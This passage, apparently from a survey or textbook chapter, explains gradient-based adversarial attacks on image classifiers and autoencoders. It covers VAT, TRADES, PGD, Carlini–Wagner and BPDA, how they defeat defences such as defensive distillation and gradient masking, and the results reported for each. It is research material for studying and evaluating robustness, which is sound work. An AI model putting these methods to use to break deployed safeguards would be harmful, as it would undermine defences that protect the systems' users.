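4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if more accuracy is needed, then return εd.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) extended the experiments and set ξ to 0.000001 throughout. The final perturbation was far larger, with a best ε of 2.0 on MNIST with all labels.

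For example, in logistic regression with weights w, where the model gives the first class probability p, D(r) is approximately ½p(1−p)(wᵀr)². The worst perturbation lies along w or −w and makes this value ½p(1−p)ε²‖w‖₂². VAT therefore penalises large weights most for examples where the model is undecided.

Miyato and colleagues tested whether the direction mattered by comparing VAT with training on random perturbations, which skips the power iteration. The table gives the percentage error rates on clean test images. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

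| Data | Labelled examples | Neither method | Random perturbations | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| MNIST | 100 | – | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | – | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | – | 18.56 | 14.87 |

VAT's advantage over random perturbations was especially large on MNIST with 100 labels. When all MNIST labels were used, VAT also did slightly better than label-based adversarial training, which had an error rate of 0.71% with ℓ2 steps and 0.79% with ℓ∞ steps.

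Miyato and colleagues tested whether random perturbations did worse only because they make the training updates noisier. They averaged nine random perturbations for every update on MNIST and tuned the weight of the penalty. VAT still did better, so the choice of direction itself seems to matter.

One round of power iteration was enough in these experiments. For CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and a larger network, the error rate was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues infer that the largest eigenvalue of H was much larger than the second largest. The small number of non-zero eigenvalues must also have helped. The researchers warn that one round may not be enough for other data and models.

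Roth and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a single round is generally too inaccurate, and that this is why training on one-step perturbations gives too little protection against iterative attacks. The two findings are compatible because they concern different goals. Miyato and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on clean images, for which a roughly correct direction may be good enough. They did find that a VAT-trained network resisted virtual adversarial examples better than an ordinary one, but they made those examples with the same approximation they had used in training.

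### Two opposite directions

If v is a top eigenvector of H, so is −v, and the quadratic approximation gives both the same value. Since H has no negative eigenvalues, power iteration never reverses the component along v, so the initial random draw determines which of the two directions VAT uses.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, point out that the real KL divergence usually differs between the two. They worked out the difference for logistic regression. If p is the probability of the predicted class, the step towards the decision boundary raises the divergence by more than the opposite step does, and the difference is approximately

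⅓ p(1−p)(2p−1) ε³‖w‖₂³.

This comes from the third-order term of the Taylor expansion, which the quadratic approximation leaves out. Suppose the weight vector has length 1 and the score is 2, which makes p about 0.88. A step of length 1 gives a divergence of 0.067 towards the boundary and 0.041 away from it. The quadratic approximation predicts 0.052 for both.

The remedy is to compute the KL divergence for both signs and keep the sign that gives the larger value. Kim and colleagues used it in a new training method that reached 95.94% accuracy on SVHN with 1,000 labels, compared with 93.17% for VAT. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the figures were 85.31% and 85.13%. The method also trains on artificial examples near the decision boundary, so these gains don't show how much the choice of sign contributed.

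For deep networks, even the direction with the better sign may point away from the boundary. Kim and colleagues note that small local fluctuations in the class probabilities can send the search in the wrong direction, and that training with the VAT penalty smooths out these fluctuations.

### The small random start in TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, a form of adversarial training that compares the outputs for the clean and perturbed images. It minimises the average of

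L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) max_{‖η‖_p ≤ ε} L(f(x), f(x+η)),

where L is the cross-entropy and f(x) stands for the class probabilities. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the second penalises any change in the output nearby. A smaller λ puts more weight on robustness.

The inner search in TRADES maximises the distance between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed inputs, so the gradient is zero at the clean input. To avoid starting there, TRADES first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value. That is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image, and about 3% of the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031. The search then takes ten gradient-sign steps of size 0.007, projecting back into the budget after each one.

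Such weak noise is enough because the first sign step is the full 0.007, seven times the size of the noise, however small the gradient is. That step moves the image far enough from its starting point for the gradient to grow.

Another solution is to use the correct label in the inner search, since the cross-entropy loss normally has a nonzero gradient at the clean image. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared this with a search using the KL divergence, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. TRADES was most robust with the label when trained on the standard training set, but more robust with the KL divergence when unlabelled images were added. So the zero gradient at the start does not seriously hinder a search of several steps, provided that something moves the search off the clean image.

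### One framework for several attacks

Balda and colleagues treated the random shift as a general part of gradient attacks. In their framework, an attacker chooses a function to linearise and a convex limit on the perturbation, then solves the resulting convex problem. The attacker can repeat the linearisation and can also compute each gradient at a randomly shifted point. Balda and colleagues call this shift dithering, a term from signal processing for noise that an engineer adds on purpose. Several known attacks correspond to particular choices:

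| Attack | Function to linearise | Repeated | Random shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cross-entropy loss | No | No |
| DeepFool | Score gap to the nearest class | Yes | No |
| PGD | Cross-entropy loss | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted attacks | Score gap to the target class | Yes | Yes |
| Balda and colleagues' attack | Margin | Yes | Yes |

Shifting the gradient doesn't make the linear problem harder. Around a point η̃, the approximation is

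L(η) ≈ L(η̃) + (η − η̃)ᵀ∇L(η̃).

Only ηᵀ∇L(η̃) depends on η, so the closed-form solutions for every norm still apply with the new gradient.

The iterative version divides the budget equally among T steps:

1. Start with η = 0.
2. Draw a random shift and compute the gradient at x + η + shift.
3. Find the best linear step of size ε/T for this gradient.
4. Add the step to η, discard the shift, and return to step 2 until T steps are complete.

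Because the sizes of the steps add up to at most ε, the result always stays within the budget and needs no projection.

### Shifts that stay and shifts that don't

Balda and colleagues use the shift only to obtain a gradient, as VAT does. In PGD, the search starts from the shifted point, so the shift becomes part of the perturbation. The table above does not show this difference. Balda and colleagues describe PGD as their algorithm with a full-sized shift before the first step and none afterwards, but their algorithm would discard that shift.

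Keeping the initial shift in the final perturbation uses up some of the budget, and the shift may point the wrong way. For example, if an ℓ∞ attack shifts an input by −0.6ε and then takes a step of +ε, the final change is only 0.4ε, but it would be the full ε if the attacker discarded the shift. For a linear function, a uniform random shift followed by a single step of ε and a projection achieves three quarters of the best possible gain on average. An attack with many steps can recover the rest.

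Discarding the shift has a different disadvantage, because the gradient then comes from a point off the perturbation's path. A large shift may therefore give a misleading direction on a strongly curved function. The very small shifts in VAT and TRADES largely avoid both problems.

Some newer methods still use a large shift. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) move each input by a random amount between −ε and ε, compute the gradient there, and train on an image that includes both the shift and the gradient step. Their loss uses the correct label, so its gradient at the clean input is not exactly zero. They use the shift to vary the perturbations during training.

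### Tests on classifiers

Balda and colleagues tested their attack under ℓ∞ limits on two MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks, measuring the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused the network to misclassify. Their iterative attack did better than DeepFool and PGD, and its one-step version did better than FGSM. They also tried an attack that needs less computation because it lowers the top class's score without considering the other classes. It did about as well as FGSM.

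Iterating didn't always help much. The new attack linearises the margin, while PGD used the cross-entropy loss, and the two also divide the budget differently, so the results don't show how much the random shifts contributed. Balda and colleagues accept that PGD may still be the better choice for adversarial training.

They also tested their quick robustness measure, the average margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. They compared it with DeepFool's average relative perturbation and with the smallest ε at which DeepFool fooled the network on more than 99% of images:

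| Network | Test error | Margin ÷ dual norm | DeepFool's relative perturbation | ε for over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.076 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.9% | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.164 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 13.8% | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 5.2% | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

The four networks rank in the same order on all three measures. This agreement is encouraging but limited evidence, because all three measures rely on the same kind of linearisation and none of the networks had a defence. The more accurate of the two CIFAR-10 networks was also easier to fool.

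### Tests on autoencoders and colourisation

The zero gradient matters more in Balda and colleagues' experiments on networks that output images. They attacked two autoencoders, which compress an image and then try to reconstruct it, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They also attacked a network that adds colour to greyscale photographs from STL-10. They compared their attacks with random perturbations of the same size.

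They measured the quality of the output by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which in decibels is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(maximum pixel value² / mean squared error).

A drop of 10 dB means that the mean squared error has become ten times as large.

On the colourisation network, iterating the linear attack lowered the PSNR by more than 10 dB. In one example, the original and perturbed greyscale images looked nearly identical, but the network coloured them very differently. A single gradient taken at a shifted input therefore gives a usable direction, but here a single step did far less damage than the same budget allowed.

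On the MNIST autoencoder, the one-step quadratic attack, which maximises ‖Jη‖₂, was competitive even with the iterative linear attacks. The quadratic attack is harder to iterate because the model's output differs from y after the first step. The linear term, which was zero at the clean image, then becomes nonzero, and the simple solutions no longer apply. Balda and colleagues left this problem for later work.

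The autoencoders were harder to attack than the colourisation network. The MNIST autoencoder removed random noise from a digit but failed on a perturbation from the quadratic ℓ∞ attack. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder withstood changes to a single pixel. Using the attack to change 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels damaged the output considerably more than changing 100 random pixels did.

These results average only 20 random images per data set, and one network per task is too few to conclude that autoencoders in general are more robust than colourisation networks. PSNR is also a doubtful measure of damage to colour, because a network that paints a car blue instead of red can produce a plausible picture with a large error. The tests also don't isolate the effect of dithering. The first shift is necessary when y = f(x), but after one step the gradient is generally no longer zero, so the later shifts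 may add little.

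## 2016–2017: many small steps inside a fixed limit

Taking several steps also helps when the gradient at the clean input is usable. FGSM moves the whole distance ε based on that gradient, but if the loss is curved, the best direction changes along the way. An attacker who recomputes the gradient after each small step can adjust direction.

Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM with their many-step attack by plotting the loss of CIFAR-10 networks along straight lines from clean images to perturbed ones. The loss sometimes rose faster at first toward the FGSM image, but at the perturbation limit it was always higher for the image from the many-step attack.

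### An example with two inputs

Suppose a two-class model has two inputs, and a perturbation (η₁, η₂) changes its margin to

m(η) = 2.5 − 2η₁ − η₂ + 3η₁η₂.

Each input may change by at most 1. At the clean input, raising either input lowers the margin, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation gives a margin of −0.5 there, but it omits the last term, which adds 3, so the actual margin is still 2.5. A shorter step in the same direction also fails, because the margin never falls below 1.75 on that line.

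Three steps of 0.5, each with a fresh gradient, succeed:

| Step | Perturbation | Margin | Signs of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2.5 | (+, +) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.75 | (+, −) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (+, −) |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | −0.5 | – |

The third step would take the first input to 1.5, so the attacker cuts it back to 1. The second input ends up on the opposite side of its starting value from FGSM's result.

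### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into a loop of this kind, which they called the basic iterative method. It starts at the clean image and repeats

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t)) ),

where the clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. On the 0-to-255 scale, they set α to 1 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. For ε = 16 that is 20 steps, slightly more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget.

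They also tried a targeted version, which moves towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the clean image. A second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), gives the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network under both versions and under a single targeted step. The network's accuracy on clean images was about 78%.

| ε | One step, least likely class | Basic iterative method | Many steps, least likely class |
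|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 25.9% | 0.7% |

Iterating made a large difference when the attack had a fixed target but only a small one when it had none. FGSM, which also has no target, left the classifier's accuracy at 31% to 37% for perturbation budgets between 2 and 32.

Mądry and colleagues found a much larger gain from taking multiple steps in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, an ordinary network's accuracy was 32.7% under FGSM, 4.1% under a 7-step attack and 3.5% under a 20-step attack.

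They also give a reason not to trust FGSM alone. Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. But an attacker needs to change each pixel by at most 0.5 to turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on such images.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack on deep networks. It works as follows:

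1. Start from a random perturbation η within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + η.
3. Add the closed-form step of size α for the chosen norm, such as α times the gradient's signs for ℓ∞.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed point.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the basic iterative method is projected gradient descent without the random start. In both methods, the step sizes can add up to much more than the limit ε, so later steps can undo earlier ones.

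The projection depends on the norm. For η = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and a budget of 0.3, it gives:

| Limit | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Clip every entry to the range from −ε to ε | (0.3, −0.3, 0.1) |
| ℓ2 | Multiply all entries by ε/‖η‖₂ | (0.254, −0.152, 0.051) |
| ℓ1 | Move every entry towards zero by τ, stopping at zero | (0.25, −0.05, 0) |

The ℓ1 rule is known as soft thresholding. It follows from minimising ½‖z − η‖₂² + τ‖z‖₁, which separates into one small problem per coordinate. The attacker has to choose τ so that the result has an ℓ1 norm of exactly ε. To find it, sort the absolute values from largest to smallest as u₁, u₂, … and compute

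τ_k = (u₁ + … + u_k − ε)/k

for each k. The right τ is τ_k for the largest k at which u_k is still greater than τ_k. In the example, τ₁ = 0.2 and τ₂ = 0.25 pass this test, but τ₃ = 0.2 fails because u₃ is only 0.1. So τ is 0.25.

For images, the attack clips pixel values to their valid range after the projection. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the result may not be the nearest point that satisfies both constraints.

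Another reason PGD is awkward under an ℓ1 limit is that the closed-form ℓ1 step changes only one coordinate of the image. An attack that starts from the clean image can therefore change at most k coordinates in k steps.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

All three settings can determine whether the attack on the two-input model works. With α = 0.1, three steps from the clean input reach only (0.3, 0.3), where the margin is 1.87. With α = 1, the first step lands on (1, 1), where both gradient signs reverse, so the attack alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1) forever.

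The starting point matters because the attack can get stuck at (−1, 1), where the margin is 0.5 and every allowed small move raises it. With very small steps, about 35% of uniformly random starts end in this corner and fail, while the rest reach (1, −1), where the margin is −1.5. The chance that five independent starts all fail is about 0.5%.

Real attacks show the same effects. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.01. Forty steps can move a pixel by 0.4 in total, enough to get from its original value to the edge of the budget but not from one edge to the other. Their adversarially trained network kept these accuracies:

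| Steps | One start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty short runs did more damage than one run of 100 steps, although they also took eight times as much computation.

More steps don't make up for a poor step size. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four robust networks, with fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss tended to level off below the value reached by APGD, their automatically tuned version. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

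### Momentum and Frank–Wolfe

Momentum steadies the direction by remembering earlier gradients. The momentum iterative method, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes as an extension of the basic iterative method, keeps a running sum

g_{t+1} = μg_t + ∇L(x_t)/‖∇L(x_t)‖₁

and moves along the signs of g instead of those of the latest gradient. The division stops one large gradient from dominating the sum.

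In the two-input model with α = 1, momentum with μ = 1 breaks the endless cycle. The stored first gradient outweighs the reversed one in the first input but not in the second, so the attack goes from (1, 1) to (1, 0) and then to (1, −1), where it succeeds. Croce and Hein compared PGD with and without momentum, at three step sizes each, on 43 defended networks. The version with momentum and steps of ε/4 did best most often.

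The Frank–Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, does away with the projection. At every step it solves the linearised problem over the whole budget, which gives the closed-form step v of full size ε. It then moves part of the way from the current perturbation towards v:

η_{t+1} = (1 − γ)η_t + γv_t, with γ between 0 and 1.

A weighted average of two perturbations within a norm limit also lies within it, so the attack never exceeds the limit. With γ = 0.5, the perturbation in the two-input example moves through (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, −0.25) to (0.875, −0.625), where the margin is −0.27. Under an ℓ1 limit, Frank–Wolfe avoids the sorting that projection needs, but each v still changes only one number.

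### What 100,000 restarts found

Finding the highest loss within the budget is generally hard, because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starts to see how much the result depended on the starting point. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

In sets of 20 PGD runs on the same image, the loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps. The final losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. PGD was also run from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from each data set. The final losses for each image lay close together, with no extreme outliers.

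The perturbations themselves were about as far apart as random points within the norm limit, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along the straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. PGD was therefore finding many different local maxima with similar loss.

Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, so the linear approximation there predicts that they lower the loss. The corner (−1, 1) in the two-input model shows how this can happen. At this corner, the linear approximation predicts a rise of 1 in the margin, but the margin falls by 2. If the clean margin were 1.9 instead of 2.5, this corner would be an adversarial example despite the predicted rise. Mądry and colleagues also found that larger perturbations were less closely aligned with the gradient at the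 clean image.

### The "universal" first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues infer from these results that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. They conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input won't find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every attack of this kind.

The argument is also supported by the finding that networks trained against PGD resisted the other attacks tested. The paper adds that an attacker is unlikely to have anything better than first-order methods, since they dominate optimisation in machine learning. It compares this limit on attackers with cryptography, which defines security against attackers with limited computing time. The early version of the paper calls PGD "optimal" in its list of contributions. A later version replaces the word with "reliable" but keeps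 "universal".

The claim covers only perturbations within the same limit. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the limit passed the 0.3 used in training.

Even within the limit, the claim about first-order methods is a conjecture based on experiments. Random restarts can miss a high peak in the loss that few starting points lead to. If one start in a million leads there, 100,000 restarts miss it about 90% of the time. Mądry and colleagues accept that such peaks may exist and argue only that first-order methods would struggle to find them. But all the restarts used one algorithm, so their similar results don't show that a different first-order method would reach the same loss.

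Starts that reach similar losses can also differ in whether they make the network misclassify an image. Using 20 starts instead of one lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 2.8 points at 40 steps, or 280 of the 10,000 test images. For those images, the first start didn't cross the decision boundary, but at least one other start did.

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, tested whether one attack is best. They split known attacks into components, such as the loss, the random start and the optimiser, and recombined them into 576 attacks. No single attack was the strongest at every budget. On MNIST, they ranked 192 ℓ∞ attacks by the budget needed to push accuracy below 1%. PGD came 49th with a budget of 0.29, and the basic iterative method came 40th with 0.28. The best attack needed 0.22. This result is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of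 "universal", though it measures the budget an attack needs, not the loss it reaches at a fixed budget.

### Training against PGD, and what later attacks left

Adversarial training also uses PGD for the inner maximisation. Each weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, as in training on FGSM. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the perturbation is the only exact maximum. No small allowed change to the perturbation can raise the loss to first order at that maximum, so the weight gradient is correct even though the perturbation would change with the weights.

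Mądry and colleagues state that any exact maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. PGD reaches only approximate maxima, and the claim can fail even for exact ones when several perturbations tie, because lowering the loss at one may raise it at another. Real networks are close to this case, since Mądry and colleagues found many peaks of similar height. In practice, the loss on the perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

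These were the original results, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, strongest settings | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Mądry and colleagues then invited other researchers to attack networks trained in the same way. In *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts left 89.62% accuracy. The best listed attack, from August 2021, left 88.00%. In *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), 20-step PGD left 47.04% accuracy. Ten restarts reduced this to 45.21%, and another attack reduced it to 44.71% in August 2018. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack later reduced accuracy to 88.50% on the MNIST network and 44.04% on the CIFAR10 network.

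Years of stronger attacks thus took less than two points from the MNIST figure and three from the CIFAR-10 figure. PGD's estimates for these two networks were close to the best found since, which is good evidence that the conjecture holds as a rule of thumb.

Mądry and colleagues had expected robustness to PGD to protect even better against attackers without gradients. One entry on the MNIST list fits this expectation less well. Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but no gradients, reduced accuracy to 88.25%, lower than PGD did with 50 restarts.

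The MNIST network's first layer may explain the result. It uses only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those sets pixel values below a threshold to zero. Small changes to pixels below every threshold have no effect, so the gradient for those pixels is zero, although a larger change could still affect the output. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image.

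### What the path of an attack reveals

Researchers often judge whether a PGD attack is working by how much it improves with more steps or restarts. *MemLoss* (2025), a method that reuses old adversarial examples in training, reports that increasing either one lowered a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy only slightly, and cites this as a sign that the gradients are not misleading the attack. The result suggests that PGD had little more to gain, but a network with useless gradients can produce the same pattern. For example, very large scores can make the gradient round to zero at every starting point, in which case extra steps and restarts achieve nothing. *MemLoss* also used AutoAttack, which is a better safeguard.

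Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the whole path of the attack. The study used a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. It compared ordinary training with adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Accuracy under 20-step PGD with three restarts was as follows:

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
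| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then followed one attack per image at a budget of 0.1, on 3,000 correctly classified images for each network. The average loss rose almost identically for the two adversarially trained networks, and the final values differed by only 0.05. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a network is, since the two networks' accuracy at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 points.

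That comparison mixes two budgets. At 0.1, where Durgule measured the losses, the two accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are to be expected. The experiment does show that a path at one budget can be a poor indicator of robustness at twice that budget.

Early in the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network was still slightly more robust at the same budget. A network can therefore score well against PGD even if its gradients change direction sharply between steps, although such changes could also mean that PGD was a weaker attack on the second network.

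Durgule found that the step at which the prediction first changed separated the networks most clearly. The ordinary network's prediction changed after one step for most images, while the prediction of the network trained at 0.2 stayed the same through all 20 steps for many. Much of this separation restates robust accuracy, which also depends on how often the attack fails.

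## 2016–2018: gradients that are saturated, broken or random

A gradient attack can fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, or because one exists but the gradient doesn't lead to it. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. It makes a model look more robust than it is, and between 2016 and 2018 they found that it explained the apparent success of many published defences.

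### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which seemed to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

p_c = exp(f_c/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j/T).

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

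1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it assigns to each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

To make confident predictions at T = 100, the second network has to learn scores about 100 times larger than usual. In the last step, these scores are no longer divided by 100. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that the sum of the absolute scores averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

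Such large scores destroy the cross-entropy gradient, which shrinks with the probabilities of the wrong classes. With two classes, the shrinking factor is 1/(1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the correct class's lead. Computers usually run networks in 32-bit arithmetic, whose smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵:

| Score gap | Exact factor | Factor in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
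| 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 |
| 200, with scores divided by 100 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |

A gap of 10 doesn't hinder FGSM, because FGSM ignores the gradient's length. At a gap of 200, every entry of the gradient is zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves the image. A small random shift removes the zero gradient in attacks that compare a model's output with its own clean output, but it doesn't help here, because the gap is still huge at the shifted point.

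Dividing the scores by T before the softmax restores the gradient, and Carlini and Wagner report that this makes the L-BFGS search of 2013 work again. It did not fix FGSM, and they could not explain why. JSMA, which changes two pixels at a time, failed even when it used the raw scores. It weights every class's score equally, including those of classes with no chance of being predicted, and the larger scores of a distilled network make this flaw worse.

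### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner built an attack that doesn't use the softmax. For a target class t, it looks for the image x′ that solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·h(x′), where h(x′) = max( max_{j≠t} f_j(x′) − f_t(x′), −κ ).

The term h measures how far the best other class leads the target in raw score. With κ = 0, h stops affecting the perturbation once the target catches up. With a larger κ, it continues until the target leads by κ. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the gradient of h 100 times larger, and the attack can compensate with a smaller c.

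They chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes. h succeeded on 100% of images, while the same formula applied to probabilities instead of scores succeeded on only 44%. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its perturbations were 25% longer. Its gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one, so a weight c large enough to start the search was about half a million times too large by the end.

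To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack searches over new variables w_i, with

x′_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1).

Any value of w_i gives a valid pixel, so the image doesn't need clipping. For example, 0 gives 0.5, 1 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.998. Clipping the image after each step disturbs optimisers that use information from earlier steps, and clipping inside the loss creates flat spots where a pixel gets stuck beyond its limit. In practice the gain was small. The average perturbation had a length of 3.47 with the tanh formula, 4.11 with clipping inside the loss and 3.41 with clipping after each step.

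The weight c has to be found by a separate search. If it is too small, the attack never reaches the target class, and if it is too large, the gradient steps head straight for that class without keeping the perturbation small. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest c that succeeds, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 gradient steps each, or up to 200,000 steps per image. The optimiser usually came close to its final result within the first 1,000 steps of a round.

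They adapted the attack to two other norms. The ℓ0 version repeatedly freezes the pixel that contributes least and runs the ℓ2 attack on the rest. The ℓ∞ version penalises every change above a threshold, then lowers the threshold by 10% and starts again from the last result. Penalising the ℓ∞ norm directly worked badly because its gradient acts only on the largest change, so the search oscillates between pixels.

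All the earlier attacks failed on the distilled networks. The new ones succeeded on every image, with these average perturbations for random target classes:

| Network | ℓ0 (pixels) | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 16 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| MNIST, distilled | 19 | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 13 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 15 | 0.60 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations grew by about 80%, though they remained tiny. In the original MNIST tests, the success rate of attacks fell from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With the new ℓ2 attack, temperature had no effect on the average distance to an adversarial example, with a correlation of −0.05.

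An attacker did not even need the distilled network's gradient. Perturbations that fooled an ordinary MNIST network by a wide margin transferred to the distilled one, and their success rate reached 100% at a margin of κ = 40. Transfer between two ordinary networks reached 100% at κ = 20.

### The audit of 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. They call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design. Masking can also arise in training, for example when a network trains on FGSM examples.

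"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradient. A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because part of the model is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. A stochastic gradient changes from run to run because the model's classification process includes random steps. A vanishing or exploding gradient comes from very long computations. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.8, it shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, and if each step multiplies it by 1.2, it grows by a factor of about 80 million.

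Seven of the nine methods had one of these problems. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one in part:

| Method | Gradient problem | Data and norm | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet, ℓ2 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 5% |
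| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST, ℓ2 | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 15% |

The ℓ∞ budget was 0.031, about 8/255, except for cascade training, where it was 0.015. The first seven results are for the methods without added adversarial training. Both methods with sound gradients were forms of adversarial training, and the audit could not lower their reported accuracy.

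### A smooth stand-in on the backward pass

Many defences first change the image with some function g, for instance to remove noise, and then classify g(x). If the derivative of g is zero or undefined, backpropagation delivers nothing useful. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real g on the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. If g changes the image only slightly, the stand-in can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The gradient is then

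∇ₓL(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤL(u) at u = g(x).

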